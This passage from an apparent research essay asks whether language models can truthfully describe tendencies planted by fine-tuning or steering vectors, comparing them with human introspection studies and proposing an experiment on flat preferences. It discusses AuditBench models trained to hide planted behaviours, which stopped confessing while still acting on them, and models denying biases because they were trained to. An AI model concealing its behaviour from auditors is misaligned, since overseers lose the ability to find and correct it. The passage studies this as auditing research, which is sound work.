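Some planted tendencies are more like injections: the steering vectors that made models take risks amount to a permanent injection. Macar and colleagues suggest that describing such a tendency may involve some of the same mechanisms as detecting an injected concept. Researchers could add a vector for caution and ask the model first whether something has altered its attitudes, and then how. This would test whether the model registers the change or the vector just makes the right word more likely.

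The injection experiments show that a model's statements about itself can depend on what is happening inside it, so those statements aren't all borrowed from human writing. But the experiments give a developer little reason to trust a model that denies having a bias. Opus 4.1 correctly reported only about one in five injected concepts, even when Lindsey told it what to look for and used the best settings.

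## Where the comparison between people and networks holds and where it fails

A taught rule usually differs from a diffuse influence in several ways. The clinician heard her rule in words, remembers the lesson, has applied the rule for years and regards a high score as a good reason for a diagnosis. None of this is true of the shopper who was influenced by the position of the stockings, so comparing the two can't show which difference made the clinician's report better. Other human cases add a fifth difference, which is whether the rule can be described briefly. People could state the sorting rule "long lines go in A", but not the rule that combined length and angle.

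An argument from people to language models works only if, for each human property it relies on, the network has a counterpart that affects self-reports in the same way.

| Property in people | Nearest property of a network | Same prediction about self-report? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone taught the rule in words | Training text describes the behaviour | Mostly |
| The rule has a short description | The network already has an internal pattern for the concept | Partly |
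| The cause seems a good reason for the response | Human writing often links the cause with the response | Probably, on thin evidence |
| The person remembers learning the rule | None that is clear | No |
| The person has practised a lot | More training on examples | No |

The comparison holds best for verbal instruction. In AuditBench, models trained on documents describing a behaviour confessed to it more often than models trained on demonstrations of it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this difference remained after they trained both kinds of model not to confess. But training on descriptions can also change how a network behaves, whereas verbal instruction did not change how people behaved in the sugar-factory experiment.

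In a network, the counterpart of a short description is an internal pattern that the network can already use, like the one for caution that Wang and colleagues found. Plunkett and colleagues' models probably had no single pattern for 500 random weights, yet the models reported the weights with some accuracy. This suggests that a short description helps but isn't necessary. But each weight is a simple fact on its own, so a closer counterpart of the difficult sorting task would be a tendency that no phrase or single number can express.

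An explanation that seems plausible to people is often also common in the text a model learned from. If many writers say that people choose a flat for its kitchen, a model is likely to write "because of the kitchen" whether or not the kitchen mattered. We would therefore expect models, like people, to name plausible causes too often and implausible ones too rarely. The tests with birds and blond celebrities fit this prediction, but the influences in them also differed in ways other than plausibility.

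The comparison with people wrongly predicts that more practice will make a model's reports less accurate. As a person turns a rule into a habit, her actions depend less and less on the rule she can state. But further training on choices made the largest Qwen3 model's reports much more accurate.

Training also differs from ordinary practice. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a conversation changes a person's brain but doesn't change a model's network. A model could decide a million loan applications without forming a habit, because the decisions wouldn't alter its weights.

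### Reports without a remembered lesson

Fine-tuning a model on risky choices resembles conditioning more than instruction. It makes some responses more likely without stating a rule, much as the experimenter's "uh-huh" made people say more plural nouns. Some models can still describe what they learned this way, which suggests that conditioned responses are not always impossible to report.

Conditioning was never a reliable guide in people, since later researchers found that those who learned from the murmurs could usually say why. But those people could remember hearing the murmurs, and models don't seem to need a memory of that kind. In one question, Bozoukov and colleagues told the model that researchers had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and asked which way. Models answered the questions about risk correctly even when the researchers left the models' weights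 unchanged and only added a steering vector to their internal activity. The question's premise was false in those tests, because nobody had fine-tuned the model, but it still named the right tendency.

A clinician who knew her rule only from the lecture could not state it if she forgot the lecture. These results give no reason to expect the same of a model, though they don't show that models never recall their training text.

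### One set of weights

A clinician can learn to describe her work differently without working differently. In a network, the same weights produce both the decision and the statement about it, so training on either can change both. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained a model to give explanations that matched its original behaviour. The training also changed the model's behaviour, and its explanations ended up matching the new behaviour better than the original.

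The new behaviour might have been easier to explain. To check this, the researchers trained a second model to explain the first one. The second model scored 78.5%, which matched the first model's score on the original behaviour but was lower than the first model's score when explaining its own new behaviour. This suggests that a model has a real advantage in explaining its own behaviour. The result is also more hopeful than Blandfort and Pawar's, whose trained models were partly describing how they used to behave.

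A model's decision and its explanation come from the same weights, but this doesn't guarantee that the explanation uses whatever drove the decision. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation, after it has given the answer. That computation might use the feature behind the decision, or it might generate a plausible story from the answer alone.

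Researchers can't tell from the wording of the explanation which of these happened, because a feature can shape an explanation without appearing in it. Suppose the sentence about religion made the loan model more favourable to an applicant and also made its explanation emphasise his steady income. Someone reading the explanation would see no mention of religion and might wrongly conclude that religion played no part in producing it. Researchers have to examine the network itself to find out.

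### Training what a model says about itself

Developers can also change a model's self-description on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one adapter to plant each AuditBench behaviour, then froze that adapter. They collected conversations in which a model had confessed, had another model rewrite the answers to remove the confession, and trained a second adapter on the result. With both adapters, the models confessed far less often but still showed the planted behaviours more strongly than the original model did. The second round of training also included examples of the behaviour, so it didn't train self-description alone.

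Like models, people learn from others how to talk about themselves, and they may hide what they know. But a developer could retrain a model's answers about its behavior without changing the behavior, and nobody could do the same to a shopper choosing stockings. A shopper who denies that position affected her choice probably doesn't know that it did or is embarrassed to admit it, whereas a model may deny a bias because a developer trained it to.

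The same doubt applies to fluent admissions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld cite two lines of research, one of them Šekrst's own, which conclude that models get their vocabulary for describing themselves from training, not from their internal states. If so, a phrase like "I tend to prefer" isn't evidence that a model has consulted those states.

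### Borrowed psychology

Nisbett and Wilson's subjects took their causal theories from their culture, while a language model takes its theories from text, including writing on psychology. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, describes the problem this causes when models explain human decisions. A model told that someone turned down a gamble can attribute the choice to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. It may do so because textbooks discuss gambles in those terms, even though it has no evidence of why that person declined.

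A model could explain its own choices in the same way, but then one prediction from the human research may not carry over. Most shoppers would find position an absurd reason for choosing stockings, but a model may have been trained on accounts of the 1977 study, which made that reason famous. The model might report a position effect more readily than a shopper would, and might report one it doesn't have.

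A fair observer control for a model needs an observer that has learned from the same texts. Otherwise the model may seem to have insight into itself when it only knows more psychology than the observer.

### What would count as looking inward

Philosophers disagree about how people know their own minds. On one view, people detect their mental states directly, through something like an inner sense. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without watching her own behavior. On another view, people infer their own states much as they infer other people's. Singh and colleagues criticize only claims that models have the direct kind of self-knowledge, and accept that the inferential kind is easier to show.

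Comșa and Shanahan defend a definition of introspection in the inferential tradition and test it on two examples. In the first, they asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its writing process. Gemini said it had jotted down ideas, pictured elephants on the savanna and read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They reject this account as an imitation of what human writers say about their work.

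They accept the second example, which concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". The temperature shaped the sentence, which in turn shaped the answer, so the report was accurate because of the state it described.

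Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too generous. Suppose someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can then say correctly that she has a fever, but anyone else could have learned it the same way. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

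They also repeated the temperature test with four other models. The models nearly always said their temperature was high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, a model judging its own sentences was no more accurate than a different model judging them. Neither did better than guessing, so this test shows that the models couldn't report their temperature, but it gives little evidence about which would have the advantage on a task they could do.

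Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments that seemed to show more direct access. In one of these experiments, earlier researchers had sorted short texts into two groups by a model's internal activity while it read them. After seeing some examples, the model could predict which group a new text belonged to. But simple classifiers given only the words of the texts, without access to the model's later processing, did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues formed groups unrelated to the meaning of the texts, the model did little better than if it had always named the larger group.

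Some researchers would not count a model's report as introspection even if it drew on information that no outsider has. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the network's activity exceeds some threshold. The rule could reliably detect tampering from information inside the network without monitoring the network's states as such. To show that a model does more than this, researchers would need evidence about how the network is organised as well as accurate reports.

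The stricter definitions matter to someone looking for faults in a model because they help determine whether the model's report adds anything to what its answers already show. If a model can detect its bias only by reading its own answers, a separate program could read the same answers, and its report wouldn't be shaped by the model's training in how to talk about itself.

### Whether to keep the comparison

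The best argument for keeping the comparison concerns evidence and doesn't require brains and networks to work alike. In both, one process can produce a decision and another can produce a fluent reason for it. Šekrst and Geld describe a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. His speaking hemisphere saw a chicken claw, and the other saw a snow scene. His left hand, controlled by the hemisphere that saw the snow, picked out a picture of a shovel. He gave a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the snow, saying that people use shovels to clean out chicken sheds.

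*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) draws this parallel but calls it a "speculative analogy". *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) suggests that language models may do something structurally similar to confabulation, since a system built to produce plausible text will produce plausible explanations whether or not they match the causes of its output.

Wu's choice-blindness experiment allows a closer comparison because he also ran it on people. Fifty participants chose the better of two chatbot responses, and on 200 trials he then showed them the rejected response as if they had chosen it. They failed to report 91% of these switches. One participant praised the switched response as accurate, although it contained factual errors. Most of Wu's models did far better, but the models could reread their first answers and the people couldn't, so the error rates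 are little evidence of who has more self-knowledge. Both people and models can write a convincing defence of a choice they didn't make.

But the human explanations weren't all invented. Some participants who missed a switch gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2021 experiment by Rebouillat and colleagues in which people's reports drew on both internal evidence about their decision and what the experimenter told them. Misleading feedback had more effect when the internal evidence was weak. Dismissing a model's explanation because "people just make things up too" therefore relies on too simple a picture of people.

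Others argue that if people's reasons are often wrong, it is unfair to reject a model's reasons for the same fault. Wang replies that psychologists treat people's verbal reports as data whose value depends on how they obtain them, and don't take those reports at face value either. On this view, the parallel is a reason to put models through the same checks. Wang is discussing models that explain people's decisions, but the reply applies equally well to models that explain their own.

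The main argument against the comparison is that it hides how differently people's and networks' reports arise. Šekrst and Geld examine a tool made of two networks. The first turns a snapshot of a model's internal activity into an English description, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. They imagine a description claiming that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activity, in which case the second could be false with little or no loss of reward.

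A shopper can likewise point to the pair she chose and be wrong about why she chose it. But Šekrst and Geld warn against carrying the human framework over directly. Ericsson and Simon's rules for trusting a report apply to people describing what they attend to during a task, whereas the tool interprets a stored snapshot afterwards. Also, if a woman says that coriander tastes of soap to her, others believe her because people are generally reliable about how things taste to them. Nobody has shown that what the tool writes about a state's purpose reliably matches what the state does.

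There is also evidence that models' explanations contain more than stock reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its further answers, and compared it with an explanation of the same answer written by a model from a different family. In all five families tested, the model's own explanations helped more. If they contained only plausible stock reasons, the replacements should have worked as well. But a closely related model might have written an equally useful explanation, so the advantage could come from similarity between the model that writes the explanation and the model being explained, a problem that also arose with judgments about grammar.

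*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) goes further, claiming that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond in a given situation. It also reports that skill at this on one task doesn't carry over to others in a straightforward way. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

Two lessons from the human research still hold despite these objections, because neither depends on how a brain works. A person or model can give a plausible reason instead of the true one, and may give an accurate report without having access to the cause. The objections do more to weaken the idea that researchers can use how a model acquired a tendency to predict whether it will be able to describe it. The comparison fails for two of the five properties in the table, memory of the lesson and amount of practice, which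 are the two that depend most on a person's history.

### A proposed experiment

The clinician learned a plausible rule from a description, whereas the effect of position was neither described to the shopper nor plausible. The original contrast therefore leaves out two combinations, a described tendency with an implausible cause and an undescribed one with a plausible cause. The proposed design below, which uses invented numbers, would test all four.

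1. Researchers list 20 features of rental flats, each with two versions. Ten are reasonable grounds for a choice, and people differ about which version they like, such as furnished or unfurnished. The other ten are unreasonable, such as an odd or even street number. This gives 40 possible preferences.
2. They train each preference into two copies of a model. One copy reads documents saying that it chooses this way, and the other sees examples of such choices without any description. Both kinds of training use the same name for the model. There are 80 copies in all, with 20 in each of the four groups.
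3. They adjust the training until every copy picks its preferred version 80% of the time when two flats are otherwise identical.
4. In a new conversation, they show each copy the list and ask which feature affects its choices most, and which version it prefers.
5. An observer, which is the original model without any of this training, answers the same questions about "a model that chooses between flats".

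The observer acts as what Wang calls a weaker rationalizer, a system that can offer a good reason without tracking the real one. If it always says the model prefers furnished flats, it will be right about one copy in 20 in each plausible group and none in the implausible groups. A copy that relied only on general beliefs would be right no more often.

In the table, "high" means far more accurate than the observer.

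| Where the report comes from | Described, plausible | Described, implausible | Demonstrated, plausible | Demonstrated, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General beliefs about choosing flats | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Recall of a description | High | High | About 5% | About 0% |
| Anything learned, but only if it sounds reasonable | High | Low | High | Low |
| Whatever drives the choice | High | High | High | High |

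The recall and plausibility explanations predict the same results for the first and last groups, which correspond to the clinician and the shopper, but different results for the middle two. If copies could report a described preference for even street numbers but not a demonstrated preference for furnished flats, the description would matter more than the plausibility of the cause. If they could report the preference for furnished flats but not the one for even street numbers, plausibility would matter more. If both matter, accuracy might be highest in the first group, lowest in the last and in between in the other two.

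Wrong answers would also be informative. If a copy that follows street numbers says it cares about furniture, it has given a plausible reason instead of the true one, whereas if it says it doesn't know, it has only failed to detect the influence of the street numbers.

High accuracy in all four groups still wouldn't prove that the reports draw on whatever drives the choices. A copy might have inferred the rule from its examples during training and stored it as a description. The researchers could show the original model a sample of the same training text and ask what preference training on it would produce. If the original model answered as accurately as the trained copies, the information in the text would be enough to explain the copies' reports.

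The next step would be to look for differences that the text can't explain. Researchers could train several more copies on the same text for the same length of time, but in different orders. Some copies might end up with stronger preferences than others, say 90% in one and 70% in another. Someone who had read only the text would give the same estimate for both. If each copy correctly reported its own strength, its report would contain information specific to that copy.

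Even this has another possible explanation, because a copy that learned the text more thoroughly might both follow the preference more strongly and describe it more emphatically. So the researchers would also need to weaken the part of the network that produces the preference and see whether the report weakens too. They would have to check that they hadn't just damaged the copy's ability to talk about flats, for example by asking it what the documents or examples had been about.

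AuditBench is the closest existing experiment, but it didn't match the strength of the planted behaviours, vary the plausibility of their causes or compare the models' confessions with an observer's guesses. Matching the strength would create another problem. If documents plant a preference faster than examples do, or if models learn preferences about furniture faster than preferences about street numbers, the groups will need different amounts of training. Since further training can make reports more accurate, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with more and less training to rule this out as the cause of any difference between the groups.
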